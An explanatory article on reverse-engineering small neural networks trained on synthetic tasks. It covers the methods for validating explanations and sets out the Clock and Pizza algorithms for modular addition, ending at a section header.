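# Reverse-engineering neural networks trained on simple synthetic tasks, and redesigning them to be easier to read

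## What it means to reverse-engineer a network, and why researchers use artificial tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations that its weights and activations carry out. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the constants in it, and the activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them over thousands of small steps until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. The people who build a network choose its shape and its training examples, but not the method it uses to reach its answers, which they usually do not know.

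In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program whose source code is missing, leaving only machine instructions. The network's architecture corresponds to the machine that runs the program. Reverse engineering means turning those instructions back into something a person can read. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, describes the goal as a complete specification of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Researchers are still far from that goal for large language models, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Researchers have come closer with very small networks trained on synthetic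 tasks, in which a known rule generates both the inputs and the correct answers.

### The parts of a small network

A neuron takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, usually along with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. In small networks that function is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

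A network with one neuron can perform a synthetic task such as finding the larger of two numbers. The neuron takes inputs *a* and *b* with weights 1 and −1 and no bias, and the network adds *b* to the neuron's activation to get its output. For *a* = 7 and *b* = 4, the activation is ReLU(7 − 4) = 3 and the output is 4 + 3 = 7. For *a* = 4 and *b* = 7, the activation is ReLU(−3) = 0 and the output is 7 + 0 = 7. The network works for any two numbers because *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*) always equals the larger one.

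Larger networks arrange neurons in layers. A layer's activations form a vector (a list of numbers), and the weights between two layers form a matrix. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer multiplies its input vector by one matrix, applies ReLU or a similar function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Most of the networks that researchers now study are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, digits or other symbols. An embedding table supplies a vector for each token. At every position in the sequence the network then keeps a running total, the residual stream: it starts as the embedding, and each layer adds its own output to it. For one standard layer,

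*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. Each layer adds its output to the stream. This makes the network easier to understand, because a researcher can split the final vector into a sum and calculate how much each layer contributed to it.

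The MLP layer works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head scores every earlier position, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, mixes vectors from those positions in these proportions, and adds the result to the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that this operation splits into two parts that researchers can study separately. One product of matrices determines which positions a head copies from, and another determines what it copies and in what form.

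The last matrix, called the unembedding, converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the network's answer.

An older design, the recurrent network, reads its input one item at a time. Its only memory is a vector called the hidden state. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the next item, for instance as *h*ₜ = ReLU(*Wh*ₜ₋₁ + *Ux*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the item and *W* and *U* are matrices that stay the same at every step. A transformer can use attention to retrieve information from the third item in a list, whereas a recurrent network has to keep any information it will use from that item in the hidden state until the end.

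### What an explanation has to contain

Reverse-engineering a network means explaining what it represents, how it transforms those representations, and how it reads out the answer. In the one-neuron network, the inputs represent the two numbers directly, the neuron computes how much *a* exceeds *b* (or zero if it does not), and the output adds that excess to *b*. In a larger network, the representation is usually the hard part to work out, because the network may store a number in a form that doesn't resemble one.

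The unit of representation is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. A direction is a particular mixture of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. Features in an MLP layer might line up with single neurons, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neurons preferred axes. The residual stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

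Even a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, because one weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one by one. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

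A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. To explain a circuit, researchers identify the features at each stage and use the weights between them to show how the earlier features produce the later ones.

### From vision models to small transformers

People looked inside networks long before the field had a name. Barez and colleagues trace this work back to 1969, when Minsky and Papert studied which functions particular network designs could and could not represent. They also include Elman, who in 1991 tracked how a recurrent network's hidden state changed as it processed a sentence word by word. In the 2010s, researchers visualised what the layers of image networks respond to, and found that some single neurons in recurrent networks kept track of quotation marks and brackets.

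Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a more demanding kind of work, and *Zoom In* made the case for it. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed that individual neurons and even individual weights deserve serious study, and reported spending thousands of hours on InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim. Their most developed example was a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves in one orientation and together cover all orientations.

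Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied the approach to transformers, starting with the simplest ones they could make. Their transformers had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, a large language model of the time, and had no MLP layers. They left these out because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers", and they called the omission a major weakness. The small transformers still learned from ordinary text, which has no rule that a researcher could use to work out the one right continuation.

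### What an artificial task adds

With a synthetic task, researchers know the rule, so they can always tell whether the network is right. They can also generate every input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a transformer that adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and a computer can run the network on all of them in moments. Researchers can therefore check a claim about what a neuron does on every input, which would be impossible for English sentences. The network is also small enough to inspect in full. Theirs had one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons, and an embedding of 128 numbers for each token.

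Even when researchers know the right answers to a task, they may not know how a trained network computes them. There are many ways to add, for example, and training may produce one that no person would use. To know the method in advance, researchers must set the weights by hand or compile a program into them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends such networks for checking whether an interpretability tool works at all. When a network learns a synthetic task, researchers still have to discover its method, but the simple setting makes the method easier to find than in a network trained on real-world data.

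Sharkey and colleagues liken small networks to the fruit flies and mice of biology, which many laboratories study closely so that they can check each other's results. They also warn that methods developed on toy networks may fail on the larger models whose safety motivates much of the work.

### Tests of an explanation, from weak to strong

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into components, describing what each does, and validating the descriptions. They complain that researchers have too often skipped validation and presented hypotheses as conclusions. Several convincing interpretations later turned out to be false. Some validation tests are much stricter than others, and the one-neuron network above, run on all 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9, can illustrate the differences.

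The easiest way to test an account of a network is to check whether the network's parts have the form they should have if the account is right. For example, a neuron that recognises a large curve by detecting small tangent curves along it should have positive weights in the shape of that curve. The weights that Olah and colleagues plotted had this pattern. But a pattern can be present in a part that the rest of the network doesn't use, and a striking pattern in the large weights can distract researchers from many small weights that together matter.

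More exacting is a formula for the activations, with a measure of how well it fits. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (mean squared error of the formula) / (variance of the actual activations).

A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means that the formula does no better than always guessing the average. A high value can be misleading. For example, someone who misses the kink in the one-neuron network might describe the neuron by the best-fitting straight line, 1.65 + (*a* − *b*)/2, which explains about 75% of the variance. But if we replace the neuron with this formula and round the output to the nearest whole number, the network gets only 26 of the 100 pairs right, where the original got all of them, because the line leaves out the kink that the network needs. The percentage alone can't show whether a formula explains enough of the variance, because that depends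 on how the rest of the network uses the unexplained part.

Ablation tests cause and effect. The researcher removes a part of the network, or fixes its activation at a constant such as its mean, and sees how the answers change. Barez and colleagues distinguish between ablating a circuit, which tests whether the behaviour needs it, and ablating everything else, which tests whether the circuit is enough by itself. A good account of the network predicts in detail how ablation will change the answers. With the one neuron fixed at zero, the network outputs *b*, which is correct whenever *a* is no larger than *b*, as in 55 of the 100 pairs. With the neuron fixed at its mean of 1.65, the rounded output is *b* + 2, which is correct for only 8 pairs. An ablation result therefore means little unless one knows which constant the researcher used. Ablation can also miss a part that matters if another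 part does the same job. And it can put the network into a state that no real input produces, so that the errors reflect that state rather than the loss of the part. Causal scrubbing, a more careful method related to ablation, avoids some of these problems by swapping in activations from another real input which, according to the account, should make no difference.

A harder test of a description is to build the mechanism from it. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their own account of it, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. Vague accounts fail this test because the researcher must choose a value for every weight. Success proves that the described method can perform the task, though the trained network may still use a different one.

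In the most demanding test, the researcher deduces the network's accuracy from the account. The 55% above is a small example of such a mechanistic estimate, since we can get it by counting the pairs in which *a* is no larger than *b*, without running the network. Olah and colleagues foresaw that for small enough circuits, statements about behaviour would become questions of mathematical reasoning. In a trained network the reasoning is much harder than counting, because the weights are never as clean as 1 and −1, and the researcher has to work out how often the accumulated imprecision pushes a wrong answer's logit above the right one's. This also makes the test strict, because the researcher can't ignore an unexplained remainder that might change answers. The test is most informative for networks that make mistakes, since anyone can guess 100% for a perfect one. Even then, a wrong account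 can give the right figure by luck. An account of the ablated network that swapped *a* and *b* would also give 55%, but it would be wrong about which questions the network fails. A researcher who can list every input can check for this by comparing the predicted failures with the actual ones, pair by pair.

All of these tests apply to a single set of trained weights. Barez and colleagues count stability as a separate requirement because a finding may change with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. An account can be correct in every detail for one network and fail for another that learned the same task with a different seed.

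## Adding numbers on a clock face: the first detailed success

On a clock face, four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Modular addition works the same way with any number *p* in place of twelve, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their small transformer does this for *p* = 113, in such detail that the network became a standard test case for the field. The network had learned on its own to do the addition using trigonometry.

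### The late jump from memorising to generalising

The project began with a puzzle in *Grokking*, where Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition and division with remainders, showing each network some entries and testing it on the rest. In their most striking run, on division modulo 97, the network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It needed close to 1,000,000 steps to do as well on the test entries, and it barely generalised during the first 100,000. They named this late jump grokking. They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and saw the numbers arranged in a ring, but they did not explain how the network used it.

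Nanda and colleagues set up a simpler version. The input has three tokens, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Each number is a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on a random 30% of all possible pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each with one pass through all the training pairs and one adjustment of the weights. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each adjustment, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

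The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, the test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. By then the network must have had some general method of adding, because it was correctly adding thousands of pairs that were not in its training data.

### How the network turns addition into rotation

Numbers can be added on a dial with *p* equally spaced marks and a hand that moves forward *k* marks for every unit of the number it represents. The number *a* puts the hand at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is the number of times the hand goes round as *a* runs from 0 to *p*. Adding *b* turns the hand by a further *wb*, to *w*(*a* + *b*). No separate step is needed to take the remainder after dividing by *p*, because two sums that differ by *p* differ by *k* full turns and leave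 the hand in the same place.

The network does this with the hand's coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of its angle. First, the embedding table supplies cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for the first number, and cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for the second. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same project, points out that this step is easy. The table has a separate entry for each number, so training can store any values there, and the network never has to calculate a cosine.

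Next, the attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers according to the identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

This is the difficult step, because the matrices in a network only form weighted sums, whereas the identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*.

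Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer *c* the logit

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

This step also involves products, but cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants for each answer, so they can be the weights of the output layer. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only when *c* is the remainder of *a* + *b*. Nanda and colleagues called this method Fourier multiplication, and later papers call it the Clock algorithm.

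A small case shows the steps. Take *p* = 7, *a* = 3, *b* = 6 and the single frequency *k* = 1, so that *w* is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The embedding gives cos(3*w*) = −0.901 and sin(3*w*) = 0.434 for the first number, and cos(6*w*) = 0.623 and sin(6*w*) = −0.782 for the second. The identities then give

cos(9*w*) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22,

sin(9*w*) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.97.

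Combining these two values with the constants for each answer produces seven logits:

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The highest belongs to 2, which is indeed the remainder of 9 after division by 7.

### Why 113 numbers need several frequencies

With seven numbers, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours, but with 113 numbers and the lowest frequency, the neighbours score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985 and the gap is only about 0.0015. Choosing another single frequency doesn't widen this gap, because 113 is prime and a different *k* only shuffles the same 113 scores among the answers. At frequency 14, for example, the next-highest scores belong to the answers 8 places away from the right one, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one mark short of a full turn.

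In exact arithmetic, a lead of 0.0015 would still be enough to get every answer right. But training pushes the probability of the right answer towards 1, and each answer's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its logit. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as the next most probable answer, the lead has to be ln 100, or about 4.6, so the network would have to multiply its single cosine by about 3,000. That would take large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

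Adding several frequencies solves the problem, because every wave peaks at the right answer, but the wrong answers that score almost as high differ from wave to wave. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, an answer 8 places off scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer 16 places off scores well at both, but badly at frequency 52. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer more than 2.6, so multiplying the sum by 2 would be enough to give the lead of 4.6. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a smaller network that adds modulo 67, which used the frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. They give the same explanation, that using several frequencies improves the answers without larger weights.

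### Evidence from the weights and activations

The clue to this method, which isn't apparent from the raw weights, was that almost everything in the network went up and down periodically as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform makes such patterns visible by rewriting a list of numbers as a sum of waves and giving the strength of each. A list of 113 numbers has 56 frequencies to consider (*k* and 113 − *k* count as one). A network that made no special use of waves should show all 56 at roughly similar strength. In this network's embedding table, only six stood out, and the later layers made significant use of five of them, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

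The matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits was just as orderly. The logits could depend on up to 113 independent combinations of neuron activations, but they depend on only about ten, so the matrix has a rank of about 10. A cosine and a sine of *c* at each of the five key frequencies reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size.

If the account is right, those ten quantities must be cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) at the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that a single wave in *a* + *b* explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in each quantity. At frequency 14, for instance, the first quantity was 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), plus smaller terms. The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal and opposite, and they very nearly are. The researchers fitted them separately, so the match is unlikely to be an accident.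 At the network's output, a weighted sum of five cosines, cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) at each key frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits. This formula has five adjustable numbers, while there are more than 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of *a*, *b* and *c*.

A simple formula also describes most individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, the formula uses only sines and cosines of *a* and *b* at one frequency, and products of two of these, and explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Each of these neurons affects the logits only through waves of its own frequency.

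Even when the percentage is high, the remaining error can matter, as it did for the straight-line formula in the one-neuron network. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer), so a perfect network would score 0, and one that gave all 113 answers the same probability would score ln 113, or about 4.73.

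| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the sum of five cosines | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove all but the key frequencies from the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

The last row shows that removing ten of the layer's 512 dimensions makes the network do worse than if it gave every answer an equal chance. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

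Several replacements even lowered the loss, so the part of the logits that the formula omits seems to be noise that slightly worsens the answers. All the losses except the last are practically zero, though, so the improvement matters less than the fact that the simplified network still works.

The account also held for other training runs. Four networks with different random seeds each had three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks, and removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Nanda and colleagues then varied the share of pairs used for training, the number of layers and the value of *p*, and concluded that every network that generalised with weight decay used some version of the method. But in one network trained on 80% of the pairs, the sum of cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the logits, so that network may also be using another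 method.

### What changes before the jump

Between epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400, the training loss and the test loss barely moved, so the network appeared to have stopped learning. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they defined two progress measures to track how much of the final method was already present in saved copies of the network from that period.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies. If it is low, the rotation method already works, even if other parts of the network are spoiling the result. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should not depend on a few particular waves, so removing five frequencies should hardly affect them. A low excluded loss therefore indicates that the network gets its training answers from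 memory, and a rising one indicates that it increasingly gets them by rotation.

The two measures show three phases of training. During memorisation, which lasts for the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss falls along with the training loss while restricted loss stays high, because the network does not yet use the key frequencies. During circuit formation, which lasts until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, although the network's accuracy on the test pairs hardly changes. During cleanup, which lasts until about epoch 14,000, the test loss drops suddenly, and so does the total size of the weights, which had been falling slowly.

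So the network builds the rotation method gradually, and test accuracy jumps only later, as weight decay removes the memorised answers. Until then, the memorised answers add noise to the logits for pairs outside the training set, which keeps test accuracy low even though the rotation method is largely in place. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay favours the rotation method because it achieves the same training loss with smaller weights. Unlike memorising, it doesn't need more weight for each additional pair.

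As this explanation predicts, grokking depends on the amount of data and on weight decay. With 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% it did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay it only memorised, though dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could also produce the late jump to generalisation. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on a simpler task with ones and zeros and found the same sensitivity to weight decay. With too little, the networks only memorised; with more, they generalised late; with still more, they generalised straight away; and with too much, they learned nothing.

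The million-step run by Power and colleagues doesn't fit so easily, because the network generalised without any weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in the training procedure can have a similar effect to weight decay, but they did not show that this happened in that run.

The progress measures are also limited in practice, because they depend on knowing what kind of solution to look for. In this case, the researchers learned that by taking apart the finished network. The measures also did not let them predict when the jump would come.

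### Why training arrives at waves

Nanda and colleagues showed that the finished network uses waves, but they did not explain why training leads to waves rather than another way of adding. Two papers from 2026 make progress on this question for a simpler, two-layer network without attention.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the training data. For any fixed *a*, the right answer is *b* moved *a* places around the circle. A matrix can represent each shift, and these matrices all have the same eigenvectors, the Fourier waves, which a shift only multiplies by a constant. When the weights start out small, the largest term in their early updates depends on the data only through these shifts. Within each neuron, each frequency therefore grows or shrinks almost independently of the others, so a wave can grow without turning into a mixture.

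According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), chance determines which wave comes to dominate a neuron. The random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. A frequency grows fastest if it starts out strong and its waves in the input and output weights are already nearly aligned, and its growth accelerates until it dominates the neuron. This would explain why different seeds gave Nanda and colleagues different key frequencies, but not why there were so few. In the network that He and colleagues studied, which had *p* = 23 and was trained on the complete addition table, the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies.

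When they held back a quarter of the table, He and colleagues also saw grokking in three stages, memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. These don't quite match the earlier stages, because the weights in their network kept growing as the test loss began to fall, whereas those in the transformer had been shrinking since the end of memorisation. Both groups attribute the trimming to weight decay. Wang and colleagues showed its role clearly by giving 10% of the training pairs random labels, most of them wrong. Without weight decay, the network learned all the labels, including the random ones, and failed on every test pair. At a suitable strength of weight decay, it didn't learn the random labels and answered the test pairs correctly. At twice that strength, it no longer learned the task.

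### What the ReLU layer does remained unexplained

The account is weakest at the middle step, where the network has to compute products. Attention produces some of them. The share of attention a head gives to *a* depends on both numbers, and the head multiplies the waves in the embedding by this share. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads form products this way, one at frequency 35 and one at 52, while the other two only strengthen the waves. The ReLU layer must therefore produce the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

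ReLU doesn't multiply anything, yet the neurons' activations contain the required products, as one can see from the formula for the first neuron, which explains over 90% of its variance. With cos *a* as shorthand for cos(*wa*) at frequency 42, and likewise for the others, it is

109 − 39(cos *a* + cos *b*) − 76(sin *a* + sin *b*) + 36(cos *a* sin *b* + sin *a* cos *b*) − 10 cos *a* cos *b* + 38 sin *a* sin *b*.

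The term with coefficient 36 is exactly sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), which the output layer needs. The last two terms would need equal and opposite coefficients to make cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), but they don't have them. The first three terms are unwanted, and they cancel only when the output matrix adds up the contributions of many neurons.

Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula's coefficients to the neuron's activations on all the pairs rather than deriving them from the weights. The formula therefore describes what the neuron does, but not why a ReLU with these weights does it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* calls the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted", and in a later self-review Nanda concedes that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand". The 79 neurons outside the group of 433 don't even have a good formula. The network has no bilinear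 layer, which would make the multiplication easier to explain because it multiplies by design.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) regard this gap as serious. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, which explains the ReLU layer of a related network as a form of numerical integration, they point out that running a layer on every possible input doesn't explain how it works. The objection doesn't overturn the rest of the account, since the replacement experiments show what the layer produces and that the output depends on it. But without an explanation of how the layer works, networks with nearly the same inputs and outputs could be adding in different ways. For example, a close relative of this transformer, with its attention fixed, uses a different method known as the Pizza algorithm.

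## Different algorithms for the same sum, and rival explanations of the same network

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. The other had its attention fixed so that it always mixed the two numbers in the same proportions. Both learned to place the numbers on circles and answered correctly, but they used the circles to compute the answer in different ways.

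### Adding by finding a midpoint

The Clock algorithm multiplies the two numbers' waves. Ordinary attention can do this, but constant attention can only average the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle.

The midpoint is nearly enough to determine the answer. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on a single line through the centre. If we cut the disc into slices around these lines, the answer depends only on which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in, which is why this is called the Pizza algorithm. The network gets the answer by doubling the line's angle. Twice 2 is 4, and twice 8 is 16, which is also 4 on the clock.

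With *w* = 2π*k*/*p* as before, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

Doubling the angle doesn't require multiplication, only absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| stays within 0.17 of cos 2*t* for every *t*. Two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The resulting logits differ from the Clock's by one factor:

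Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every answer *c*, so on a given circle it affects how far the highest-scoring answer leads, but not which answer that is. For example, with *p* = 59 and the lowest frequency, both 26 + 25 and 40 + 11 make 51. For 26 and 25, which are neighbours on the circle, the factor is 0.999, and 51 beats the next-best answers by 0.0057. For 40 and 11, which differ by 29 and lie almost opposite each other, the factor is 0.03 and the lead shrinks to 0.00015, so a little noise in the weights is enough to produce a wrong answer.

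Using several circles prevents most of these errors, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues examined relied mainly on circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. On these circles, a difference of 29 gives factors of 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. The network got 32.8% of the sums right when the researchers cut its embeddings down to one circle, 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six.

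The other three circles had twice the frequencies of the main ones. Doubling the frequency brings numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle close together, so their midpoint is far from the centre. Each of these companion circles adds −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the logits, where *w* is the main circle's frequency. For 40 and 11 at the lowest frequency, −cos(29*w*) is 0.999, so the companion circle contributes most where the main circle contributes least.

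### How a ReLU layer doubles an angle

Two absolute values only roughly approximate cos 2*t*, and trained networks use many more neurons. Zhong and colleagues examined the outputs of these neurons and confirmed that they double the angle. Yip and colleagues explained why the neurons do this, in the same kind of constant-attention network.

Each neuron measures the midpoint along its own direction, given by an angle φ. Leaving aside the distance factor, its activation is ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)). Yip and colleagues noticed that the neuron's weights to the answers also follow a wave, cos(*wc* + 2φ), with the angle φ doubled. In their main network, this doubling held almost exactly (R² above 0.99), and the angles were spread roughly evenly around the circle. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum of their contributions would become an integral that has an exact solution:

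∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the wave needed for the logits. A real layer has only 512 neurons, so it approximates the integral as a sum of thin rectangles, one for each neuron. This works because ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave, leaving a shape that contains a component at twice the frequency. The output weights pick out this component, and the rest cancels.

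When Yip and colleagues ran the network on all the inputs, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved upper limits of 48% to 70% on this error from the weights alone, without going through the pairs of numbers. The proof shows that the account captures something real about the weights, since a description with no content would allow an error of 100%. But the proven limits are more than ten times the actual errors, which Yip and colleagues attribute to their incomplete understanding of how errors from unevenly spaced rectangles cancel.

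The pattern is common but not universal. Of 151 networks trained with different random seeds, in 100 every neuron wrote the same frequency it read, and in 78 of those the doubled angle held closely at every key frequency. The explanation also covers only networks with constant attention, so it doesn't settle how the ReLU layer forms products in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

### Telling the two methods apart

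Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers, so Zhong and colleagues needed measures other than accuracy to tell them apart. One such measure, gradient symmetricity, tests whether a small change to the first number's embedding affects a logit in the same way as an equal change to the second's. It should if the network adds the embeddings first, but not if it multiplies them, because the effect of changing one factor in a product depends on the other. The average similarity between the two effects was 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the ordinary one. Constant attention more or less forces a network to add the embeddings first, so the high figure is not surprising. It rules out the Clock but doesn't show that the network uses the Pizza algorithm.

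Zhong and colleagues gave more weight to distance irrelevance, which uses the logit of the correct answer. For each difference *a* − *b*, they measured how much that logit varied among pairs with that difference. They then averaged these values and divided by the variation across all pairs. In a Pizza network, the difference largely fixes the logit, so the ratio should be near 0. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

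Yet Yip and colleagues got the opposite result when they fitted a constant-attention network's logits with all its circles in place. The Clock formula explained 98% and the Pizza formula 86%. They traced this to a weak second wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave adds the same correction as the companion circles, raising the logits of nearly opposite pairs and lowering those of close ones, which almost removes the distance factor from the total. When they counted only the contribution of the absolute-value part of ReLU, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%. A good fit to the Clock formula, such as the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported, is therefore weak evidence about how a network computed its logits.

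To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention learned the Pizza algorithm and those with a lot learned the Clock, with a clear transition between the two. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher share of ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width benefits the linear layers more than attention. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. After several attempts, the researchers also got a very wide transformer with fully ordinary attention to learn the Pizza algorithm, so the architecture makes an algorithm likely but doesn't determine it.

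Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained qualified as neither Clock nor Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met their strict criterion for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In other networks the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. When Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, gave each number an embedding of only two dimensions, networks that added modulo 17 often arranged the numbers in a grid, and the summed embeddings of pairs with the same answer clustered together. Even with the weight decay that produced the most circles, only 18 of 100 runs formed one. These networks had barely enough capacity for the task, though. At that setting, those with circles averaged 60% accuracy on unseen pairs, and those without averaged 47%.

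### Two explanations of networks that combine permutations

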